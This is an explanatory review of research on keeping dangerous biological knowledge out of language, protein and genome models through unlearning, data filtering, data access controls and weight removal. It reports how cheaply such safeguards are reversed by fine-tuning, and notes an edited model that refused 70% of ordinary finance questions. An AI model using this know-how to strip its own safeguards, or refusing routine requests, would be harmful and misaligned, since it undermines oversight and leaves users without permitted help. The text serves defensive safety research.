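Fine-tuning often leaves a model's existing abilities intact and adds a small change on top, which Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call a "wrapper" in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They trained small models to count certain letters in a string, then fine-tuned them to count a different letter. In some of these models the original skill seemed to disappear, but it began to return when the researchers disabled 5 to 15 of the model's neurons (its individual processing units).

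They also tried to stop story-writing models from producing plot twists. One procedure cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. Jain and colleagues then trained both models to write twists:

| Training steps | Twists suppressed | Twists never learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
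| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The suppressed model was well ahead after 30 steps, and the other model needed between 300 and 3,000 steps to catch up. The numbers are rough. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so each is probably based on 16 stories. But other versions of the procedure gave similar results.

Knowledge can come back quickly even if no one deliberately hid it. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught a Llama model the official code numbers of 800 medical terms, such as the one for ataxia, a loss of coordination. Before training, they asked the model for each code 50 times, with some randomness in its answers, and counted a fact as latent if at least one answer was right. The model normally gave the wrong code for most of the latent facts, so an ordinary test would have missed this knowledge.

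The model learned latent facts after an average of 2.9 passes through the training data, and the others after 11.4. After 20 passes, it had learned 98.4% of the latent facts and 69.7% of the rest. It needed one pass on average for facts that it had got right in at least a tenth of the 50 attempts. Common terms are generally easier to learn, but latent knowledge still predicted faster learning after the researchers adjusted for how often terms and codes appear in the medical literature.

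Counting the bits of information a model lacks helps explain this. The full list has 18,961 terms, so a model choosing at random among their codes lacks about 14.2 bits (log₂ 18,961). A model that already gives the right code one time in ten lacks only 3.3 bits, so training has less information to add.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also checked whether training on some facts made others appear. They trained the model on 400 codes from a list of terms about genes and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong. It got only 22 (5.8%) right at any point, far below the 88% recovery that Deeb and Roger found, and those were mostly codes it half knew. The likely reason for the difference is that unlearning suppresses a whole set of facts through the same few changes, so reversing those changes for some facts restores the others, while facts that a model never learned properly have no shared suppression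 to reverse.

### Few bits to reach, many bits stored

Relearning speed therefore measures how far a model is from using the knowledge it has. A model that relearns quickly needed to absorb few bits, as measured by excess description length. Those few bits can restore access to any amount of knowledge, just as the combination to a safe takes 20 bits whether the safe contains a postcard or a thousand files, so quick relearning doesn't show that the knowledge itself is compact.

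Korean is too large to fit into a short message, but Lee and colleagues' bilingual model recovered it quickly after unlearning because most of the information had stayed in its parameters. The English-only model had to learn the language from the training text. To learn anything about the size of the knowledge, researchers need a comparison with a model that never had it, such as the English-only one.

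Slow relearning is also ambiguous, because the knowledge may be gone or may still be in the model behind a defence that makes training inefficient. Deeb and Roger criticise tests based on relearning time for this reason. They also object that, without a baseline, nobody can say how many training steps would distinguish a hidden fact from a missing one.

If unlearning removes a compact dangerous fact from a model, an attacker has to find that fact elsewhere, and then hardly needs the model to state it. If the fact is only hidden, an attacker who doesn't know it may be able to recover it by training the model on other facts from the same field. Hidden knowledge can also return by accident. Xiao and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks undid unlearning.

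## Does leaving dangerous text out of training work?

The main weakness of unlearning is that knowledge can remain hidden in the model. Data filtering avoids this because knowledge a model never learned can't be hidden in it. But filtering has to happen before pretraining, so testing a filter means training a whole model, which is expensive. The most detailed public test is by O'Brien and colleagues from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, some on a full collection of text and some on filtered versions of it, under a computing contract worth $476,000.

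### A filter in two stages

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first 500 billion tokens came from about 410 million web pages, and the last 50 billion from a mix with more scientific papers and practice questions.

The filter targeted text on the subject of the WMDP biology questions. In the first stage, a simple program flagged every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on that subject. More than 90% of documents passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small language model trained to recognise the subject checked the flagged documents and cleared those that used some of the terms but were about something else.

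O'Brien and colleagues compared two main versions of the filter. The strong filter removed every document flagged by the first stage, which was 8.4% of the web pages and 9.4% of the final mix. The weak filter treated the web pages the same way but used both stages on the final mix and removed 5.0% of it. Even running both stages on all the text would have added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

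The strong filter removed about 34 million web pages, and many of them must have been harmless. In a test on labelled documents, the word list caught 98% of those on the target subject, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about that subject. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. They also gave every model the same amount of training, so the filtered models were trained on some of the remaining documents twice.

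### Checking that the models were ignorant

The strong filter lowered the score on the full multiple-choice test from 52.8% to 39.9%, which is still 15 points above chance. That drop is about half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance, but it may understate how much knowledge filtering removed, because a model can also beat chance by guessing from the options, for example by always choosing the longest. O'Brien and colleagues used three models to find guessable questions, and all three picked the right answer for 405 of the 1,273.

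| Score (%) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All biology questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| The 405 guessable questions | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| Version that scores each answer separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models got about half of the guessable questions right, which inflated their overall score. On a version of the test with each answer scored separately, they did no better than chance. This is good evidence that they lacked the knowledge. But the unfiltered model was only 11 points above chance on that version, so there wasn't much knowledge to remove. O'Brien and colleagues had trained the unfiltered model only until it reached about 50% on the ordinary test.

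The filtered models might also have done badly because the filter removed practice questions in the same format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 100,000 harmless multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two points and the gap between them stayed the same, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered model's lower score.

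General ability hardly changed. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell 1.7 points with the strong filter and 0.1 with the weak one. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and may be due to chance.

### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues first tested whether any hidden knowledge would return by training their models further on unrelated Wikipedia articles. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that, much like RMU, scrambles a finished model's activations on a chosen subject. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores didn't change, as one would expect if those models had no hidden knowledge.

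They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using the WMDP team's 24,453 papers on it. The test questions came from this collection, so the training material was close to ideal for an attacker. The longest runs made 10,000 parameter updates and covered 305 million tokens. A model protected only by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of this training. The filtered models improved too, but O'Brien and colleagues write that these models were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered model at the end. The researchers call this resistance rather than robustness, because they expect enough good data to overcome any filter.

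This is a large improvement on earlier safeguards, but 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the model's pretraining data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues' four training runs together took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, so the paper estimates that one full run needs about 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model.

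Maiwald and colleagues write that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report that a gap remained after that many. They may be making different comparisons. The unfiltered model also improved when it trained on the papers used in the attack, so a filtered model could reach the unfiltered model's starting score and still trail its final score. It is therefore safer to treat the $100 as the cost of the longest attack anyone tried than as the cost of full recovery. The distinction matters little for security, since another run of the same length would cost another $50, though a third and fourth pass over the same papers might not teach the model much more.

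O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is no obstacle, since anyone who can run a hundred training steps can run thousands. They think good training data will be the bottleneck, and suggest it could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time to collect. They base this estimate on the more than $200,000 that the WMDP team spent, but that sum also paid for writing the questions. Training models on the 80,000 documents that their filter scored as most relevant worked less well than training them on the same amount of text from the WMDP papers, so careful selection does matter. They didn't publish the removed documents, which would have given an attacker a ready-made collection.

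Having to collect the missing data also hinders attackers least when the dangerous knowledge is most compact. If a handful of public papers contain the missing facts, an attacker who knows which papers they are has little to collect.

### The size of the missing text

The 305 million tokens came from two passes over the same papers, so the collection contains about 152 million tokens. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 600 megabytes of plain text. An ordinary compression program might shrink it to a quarter of that size, about 1.2 billion bits, which is nearly a hundred times Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate for fluent English.

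This figure is a rough upper limit on the description length of the proxy subject for a receiver who already knows general biology. Besides the answers to the test questions, the papers contain reference lists, methods and background repeated thousands of times. A better compressor would give a smaller number.

The figure is a very poor guide to the size of the dangerous part. An answer key to the 868 harder-to-guess questions takes only 1,736 bits, at 2 bits per question. Someone with the question paper could use it to answer them all correctly without learning any biology. The amount of information a reader would need to understand the subject lies somewhere between those two numbers, and nobody has measured it. The facts that a weapons project needs could fill a few pages, and since WMDP is only a proxy, they might not be in these papers.

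### Removing words instead of documents

Harmful passages often appear in documents that are mostly about something else. A news report about a war might include two sentences about an outbreak of disease. A filter that works on whole documents has to discard the report or keep the two sentences, and models can learn from passages that short. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French, although its training text was supposed to be in English, because English documents sometimes quoted a French sentence.

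Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology, the field closest to it. A classifier estimated how likely each token was to be medical. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaced them. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents did.

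Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

where C_filtered is the computing used to train the filtered model and C_unfiltered is the computing that an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, replacing medical tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, while removing medical documents gave about 30. Both figures grew with model size.

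These ratios make the differences in performance look larger than they are, because a model's loss falls slowly as computing grows. If, hypothetically, ten times the computing lowered the loss by 15%, a slowdown of 30 would mean that the filtered model's loss was 27% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a slowdown of 7,000 would mean that it was 87% higher. The figure of 7,000 also seems to be partly an extrapolation, because an unfiltered model with a 7,000th of the largest model's computing would be smaller than any that Rathi and Radford trained. Computing for models trained in this way grows roughly with the square of their size, so their largest model used only about 900 times as much as their smallest.

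Their other tests support the main finding, though. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. With token filtering, the correctness of their answers to common health questions fell by a factor of 10 to 20. One model wrote that a red eye can be caused by factors "such as a red eye". Scores in other subjects stayed about the same, apart from a slight drop in biology.

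Relearning is the more important test for an open-weight model, and filtering's advantage on it was much smaller than 7,000. Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. A model whose training data had its medical tokens replaced needed 13 times as much text as one unlearned with RMU. A model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much, far less than the more than tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found over circuit breaking.

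The two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, but to answer a question about a particular finding, it has to learn that finding. This probably explains part of the difference in their results, and it suggests that filtering keeps specific facts from a model better than the loss figures imply.

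### When the labels are wrong

Any filter depends on a classifier that can recognise the unwanted text. Rathi and Radford's best one disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. To find out how much such errors matter, they flipped some of its decisions at random. If a classifier is right 89% of the time and one decision in ten flips, the share of correct decisions becomes

0.89 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.812

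so the error rate rises from 11% to about 19%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective. Once errors were common, further errors mattered less, because most of the benefit had already gone.

A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by also removing text that is only slightly suspicious. Rathi and Radford found that this works better as models get larger, since a large model can still learn most harmless subjects from what remains. But removing the extra text made the models worse at everything to some degree. They also found that flawed labels affected token classifiers less than document classifiers. A strong token classifier trained on the output of a weak one became more accurate than the weak one, while a strong document classifier trained in the same way became less accurate.

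Medicine is an easy subject to label because plenty of text is openly medical. Labelling was harder when Anthropic tried to filter out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). The researchers had no labelled documents, so they asked language models to write harmful and harmless ones and used these to compare six kinds of classifier.

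The best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions about what to flag, which scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means no missed documents and no false alarms. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on all the training data, so Chen and colleagues tried using it as a second check after the smaller model. The combined filter failed, because the model trained on its output did slightly better on the harmful questions than a model trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones they had used to choose a classifier.

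The smaller classifier worked better alone. It lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, science or general knowledge. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because the score fell by 2.9 points from 8.7 points above chance, which left two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. Choosing the longest answer every time would score 46% on the biology questions, well above even the unfiltered model's score, so it is hard to tell how much of either score was knowledge. The experiment helps show that filtering can be targeted, but it is weak evidence that filtering makes a model safe. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

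### Adding suppression during pretraining

The documents a filter removes can also serve as examples of what a model shouldn't learn. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested this with medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They ranked documents by medical content and removed the top 20% of the text. Then, after every 50 steps of normal pretraining, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

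They measured how much medical text each model had to train on before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the amounts in millions of tokens:

| Model size (parameters) | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then RMU | Document filter with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
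| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, suppression raised the amount of text needed to about 20 times the amount with document filtering alone. It had little effect on how well the model predicted general text. The factor was only 3 for the smallest model, which suggests that the method improves with scale, though Glarou and Jaggi used different settings for the largest models.

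In absolute terms, none of these defences lasted long, and every model eventually reached the unfiltered level. The WMDP papers average about 6,000 tokens each, so 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers and 2.09 million is about 340. The larger figure is 0.01% of the tokens the largest model had read in pretraining. The twentyfold advantage also applies only to predicting medical papers. On medical questions, the suppressed model did worse than the model with document filtering throughout the longest attack, but by the end the model with token filtering did about as badly as the suppressed one.

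It is also unclear whether suppression leaves a model with less knowledge or only makes training on the subject less efficient, a question Glarou and Jaggi leave to future work. One of their comparisons shows that a model's behaviour before an attack can be misleading. Training algorithms keep a running record of recent updates, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate records for pretraining and suppression. When the two shared a record, the model appeared to have far less medical knowledge at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of that difference disappeared within the first few steps of an attack.

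### Why toxic language is different

O'Brien and colleagues also tested their view that filtering works less well against tendencies, such as toxic language, than against facts. They used two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of them trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model did not consistently resist further training to comply with harmful requests better than the other model did. A model that has learned ordinary English already knows the words used in insults, so it needs little further training to use them that way.

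Earlier work also found that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxic text, which makes them harder to train to refuse. If the same were true of dangerous knowledge, filtering could make a model's behaviour less predictable on the subjects that matter most. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their filtered models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The model whose medical tokens were replaced declined health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and didn't start declining other questions. The researchers think this was easy to learn because the model only had to detect words that were rare in its training data. The model with document filtering declined ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

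However, the model trained with token filtering had trouble with finer distinctions, such as telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. A developer would struggle to make it discuss one and refuse the other.

### Lost knowledge and larger models

The tests of harmless knowledge in these studies can miss damage close to the filtered subject. O'Brien and colleagues checked school and college biology separately, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the proxy. A vaccine researcher would be most likely to notice missing knowledge in those two fields. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, removing medical documents raised the loss by 1.27 on medical questions and by 0.44, about a third as much, on biology questions.

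All of the models with published sizes are also small by current standards, and filtering might work better or worse on larger ones. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. But they warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that the filter misses. If a fact appears in a hundred documents, a filter that catches 98% of them would leave about two. Allen-Zhu and Li's small models had to be trained on a fact many more times than that to store it reliably, but larger models may need fewer repetitions.

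None of these experiments tried to filter out computer security, where dangerous skills overlap most with ordinary work. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

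## Does leaving out data work for models of proteins and genomes?

Developers also filter the training data of AI models that read biological sequences rather than ordinary text. Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters, just as they write DNA with four letters. A protein language model usually learns by filling in hidden letters. Evo 2, a model of DNA, learns by predicting the next letter, as a chatbot learns to predict the next word, according to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*. To do either task well, a model has to learn patterns left by evolution, such as which changes a protein can tolerate. These models can't explain a laboratory method, but researchers use them to predict what a mutation will do or to design new proteins. They are smaller than the leading chatbots and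 usually have open weights, so their developers can't rely on refusals or account checks.

### Why developers left out viruses

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released Evo 2 in versions with 1, 7 and 40 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 9 trillion letters of DNA (*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2026). They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, to avoid spreading "the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses" (quoted in Black, Hanke and colleagues, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, 2025). When users asked Evo 2 for such viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*.

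The company EvolutionaryScale did something similar with ESM3-open, the 1.4-billion-parameter public version of its protein model ESM3. The *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* reports that the company removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins.

A model that knows little about viruses is less useful to vaccine developers. Biohub's *ESM3* describes how BioNTech and InstaDeep fine-tuned an earlier model from the same family on proteins from the COVID-19 virus. Their model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. An attacker could want the same kind of prediction, and filtering the training data can't withhold it from attackers while keeping it available to vaccine developers.

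### The same model with and without viruses

To find out what a model loses through filtering, researchers need to compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on all the data. Maiwald and colleagues trained such pairs using the design of ESM-2, an older open protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 315 billion letters. Each filter removed everything the next narrower one did, and more. The broadest removed all viral proteins and any others that closely resembled them, which made up 4.8% of the entries in the database. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11% of entries.

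They tested the models in three ways. The first test measured how well a model filled in hidden letters. In the second, the model ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. They compared its ranking with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. In the third, they used the model's internal activity to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds, and calculated the percentage of correct predictions.

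Filtering made the models worse at filling in letters of viral proteins at every size. On the other two tests, the damage to viral performance grew with the model when the filter removed all viral proteins:

| Parameters | Fall in mutation correlation | Fall in correct contact predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | Not significant | 1.6 percentage points |
| 650 million | 0.07 | 1.7 percentage points |
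| 3 billion | 0.12 | 2.8 percentage points |

Performance on non-viral proteins hardly changed. The loss on hidden letters changed by at most about 0.01 bits per letter, and contact predictions improved slightly for the two largest models. This separation is cleaner than in most of the text experiments, probably because a database already labels each protein with its source organism, so filtering rarely requires guesswork.

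Filtering had more effect on larger models because the small ones learned little about viruses even from unfiltered data. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's mutation correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, both rose by about 0.23.

Even the largest unfiltered model wasn't good at this task. On one set of viral proteins, the filtered model's correlation was 0.14, and the reported results imply only about 0.26 for the unfiltered one. Results also varied widely between groups of viruses. A single family accounted for more than three quarters of the extra loss on hidden letters in the largest model, so the averages are a poor guide to how much filtering would protect against any particular virus. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of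 the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

A narrow filter achieved much of the effect of a broad one. At 650 million parameters, removing about 42 times as many entries made the damage to viral performance only 1.6 times as large, raising it from 0.15 to 0.23 bits per letter. But the broad filter did no measurable extra harm to non-viral performance, so a developer who doesn't need the model for virology has little reason to choose the narrow one.

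Very large models might learn about viruses even without viral genomes in their training data. *ViroBench* (2026) tested DNA models on identifying a virus's type and host, and found that performance depended more on the variety of viral data in training than on model size. Yet a 7-billion-parameter model trained without any viral sequences was highly competitive, and the largest version of Evo 2 matched or beat some models specialised in viruses. This may be because the genomes of animals and other hosts contain remnants of ancient viral infections, which a filter for viral genomes would miss. But identifying a virus is much easier than designing one, so these results don't show that the large models have the ability the developers were worried about.

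### What it costs to put the data back

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had missed, and counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The most expensive recovery, for letter prediction in the 3-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a standard AI chip, which comes to $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Recovering the 650-million-parameter model cost about $15, and the smallest ones less than 20 cents.

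All the models recovered within 1.4 billion letters of extra training, less than 0.5% of their pretraining data. The extra training made the 650-million-parameter model slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was less than a tenth of its gain on viral ones. The largest recovered model responded to further training on laboratory measurements almost exactly as the unfiltered model did, which suggests that little of the filter's effect remained.

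The cost of restoring a model rose with its size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But between the two largest sizes, the cost rose only about as fast as the number of parameters. If that continued, restoring a model with 98 billion parameters, the size of the largest ESM3, would cost less than $3,000. That is a long extrapolation from two sizes, but a determined group could afford even several times that amount.

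Black and colleagues had already tried to undo the filter on Evo 2, with less conclusive results. They trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter version on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans and, as a control, another copy on viruses that infect bacteria. They then tested the models on 12 human viruses held back from training. The original Evo 2 needed about 1.94 bits per letter, hardly better than the 2 bits of blind guessing. The control needed 1.90 bits and the model trained on human viruses needed 1.83, but the difference between these two was not statistically significant.

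A second test gave clearer evidence that some ability had returned. The models had to predict which mutations would help a virus escape antibodies, and that virus was not in any model's training data. The score is the probability that a model ranks a random escape mutation above a random non-escape mutation, so guessing gives 0.5. The original model and the control did no better than guessing, while the model trained on human viruses scored 0.59. A tool built for this task scored 0.8.

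Black and colleagues had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, so they couldn't tell how much of the lost ability had come back. That share is

recovered share = (retrained − filtered) / (unfiltered − filtered)

and their experiment supplies only the top line, 0.59 − 0.50 = 0.09. If an unfiltered Evo 2 had scored 0.60, the retraining would have recovered 90% of the loss. If it had scored 0.80, the share would be 30%. Maiwald and colleagues' unfiltered models supply the missing number, and show that for their protein models the share reaches about 100%. The two studies used different kinds of model, so this doesn't settle the question for Evo 2. A separate study of genome models, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also concludes that current filtering may not be very effective by itself.

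### When the missing data are public

O'Brien and colleagues expected collecting good training data to be the main obstacle to restoring a filtered language model. Collecting data is much easier for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. An attacker who knows how to train a model therefore pays for little more than the extra training.

The missing data are 1.4 billion letters from a 20-letter alphabet. Each letter takes up to 4.3 bits, so the total is at most 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. The data aren't compact, at hundreds of times Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate for fluent English, but the file is still small enough that its size gives almost no protection.

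Leaving out data gives some protection because retraining a model takes expertise. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filtering slows or deters people who would misuse open-weight biological models but does not block them, and that language models can help people remove such safeguards. If so, people will need less expertise to retrain these models as coding agents improve.

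The benefit to an attacker today also seems limited. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, notes that biological models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations and that purpose-built tools often do better. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no established test translates a change in their scores into a change in biological risk. The filters on current models are easy to undo, but they may be withholding only a modest ability. This weakness would be more serious in more capable models.

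### Restricting new data

Controlling the data themselves might work better where they aren't yet public. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what each kind of data could teach a model:

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
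| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users must prove their identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening in advance |

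At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. The environment would also stop scientists from copying out the parameters of a model trained on highly hazardous data. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, but not for training large AI models.

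The rules would cover only newly created data, since nobody can recall sequences that thousands of laboratories have already downloaded. They therefore wouldn't prevent the recovery that Maiwald and colleagues carried out for under $80. They could help if future dangerous abilities depend on data that don't exist yet, especially laboratory measurements that link changes in a virus to changes in its behaviour, which are expensive to make. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a discussion of a US National Academies report, observes that high-quality datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

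The evidence on that condition is mixed. In Maiwald and colleagues' 650-million-parameter models, leaving out some viral families had little effect on performance on the others. This suggests the models couldn't easily fill the gap from related viruses, which is encouraging for controlling data on a few families. But when the researchers trained their largest filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original shortfall on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels they propose would need revision if models can generalise well enough from such data.

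A developer could also control access to the model. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends stricter checks on users of riskier tools. This suits models that run on a developer's servers. *A world model of protein biology* explains that Biohub, a non-profit that has taken over EvolutionaryScale, blocks certain pathogen and toxin sequences on its own platform and lets researchers apply for more access. But Biohub has also published the parameters of its newest 6-billion-parameter protein model, so anyone can run it without these checks.

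### Objections from open science

Virologists depend on sharing data quickly, and restrictions could delay them during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, praises the proposed data levels but asks how they would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That answers much of the objection, but someone must first recognise the outbreak, and may need early data to do so. The exemption is also hard to reverse, because data released during an emergency stay public afterwards.

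Bloomfield and colleagues also worry that decisions on data requests could be slow or arbitrary. They say committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, with little chance of appeal. To prevent this, they propose an independent Pathogen Data Board that would write objective rules, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal for researchers. They also want Congress to fund a shared secure platform, since small laboratories couldn't afford their own.

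Supporters reply that controls would affect little data. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with one of the proposal's authors, estimates the share at 1%. EBRC (2026), a memo from an American engineering biology consortium, argues that managed access could make it safe to open and combine federal datasets that are now scattered. That would benefit researchers, but only if approvals are quick.

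Nobody has settled how much data the controls need to cover. Jaime Yassif of NTI asks whether restricting data on human pathogens would be enough, or whether governments would have to manage access to broader biological datasets. The partial recovery from non-viral measurements is a reason to worry that narrow controls would not fully withhold the capability, but broad ones would burden far more research unrelated to weapons.

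More than 100 researchers have endorsed the general idea of data controls, though not this scheme. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Otherwise, a laboratory elsewhere could publish the same measurements openly, and anyone with a downloaded model could train it on them.

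## Can dangerous knowledge be confined to a removable part of a model?

Filtering produces a single model without the dangerous knowledge, even for users such as vaccine researchers. If a model instead stored that knowledge in a separate part, the developer could delete the part from the public version and keep it for approved users. Researchers have looked for such a separation in ordinary models and have tried to create one during training.

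### A small switch in ordinary models

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, searched finished models for the weights they need to write harmful answers. They disabled the refusals of three open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, collected answers to 412 harmful requests, and gave each weight w a score:

score = w × ∂L/∂w

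Here L is the model's loss on a harmful answer, and ∂L/∂w is how fast that loss changes as the weight changes. Setting the weight to zero would change the loss by roughly minus the score, so a strongly negative score marks a weight the model relies on for such answers. The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. The zeroed weights made up 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in the smallest model.

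In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with refusals disabled, zeroing the selected weights cut the harmfulness score by 82% when the researchers accepted a loss of up to 5 points on a trivia test, and by 97% when they accepted up to 10. Zeroing random weights of similar size did almost nothing. Zeroing weights found using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answer must depend partly on the same weights.

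The altered models could still mostly recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. However, Llama misclassified 32% of harmless requests as harmful and refused 70% of ordinary questions about personal finance, both up from 2%.

These weights control whether the model produces harmful text, and the technical knowledge is stored elsewhere. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, which would have been much harder if the facts had been removed. Orgad and colleagues also tried the procedure on factual knowledge, using 1,000 trivia questions. They could not cleanly separate the facts from other abilities, which declined roughly in step with factual recall. So their results don't suggest that deleting a few thousand weights would remove a model's knowledge of a weapons-related subject.

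The switch is also less compact than the percentage makes it seem. Specifying which 40,000 of 8 billion weights to delete takes about 760,000 bits, whereas 208 bits were enough to improve a model's maths score. The weights are also spread out. Five to seven neighbouring layers were enough to control refusal, but no similarly narrow band of layers controlled harmful answers.

Safety training seems to create much of this separation. When the researchers allowed a 5-point loss on the trivia test, they could cut harmfulness under one type of attack by 92% in the safety-trained Llama, but by 47% in the version that had only been pretrained. A model learns most of its facts during pretraining, so a developer who wants to keep a subject separate probably has to intervene at that stage.

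### Choosing which weights may learn

Ordinary training adjusts all the weights according to a gradient, which shows how a small change to each one would affect the loss. In gradient routing, the developer blocks some of these adjustments depending on the training text. A passage about viruses might change only a reserved group of weights, which the developer can delete after training.

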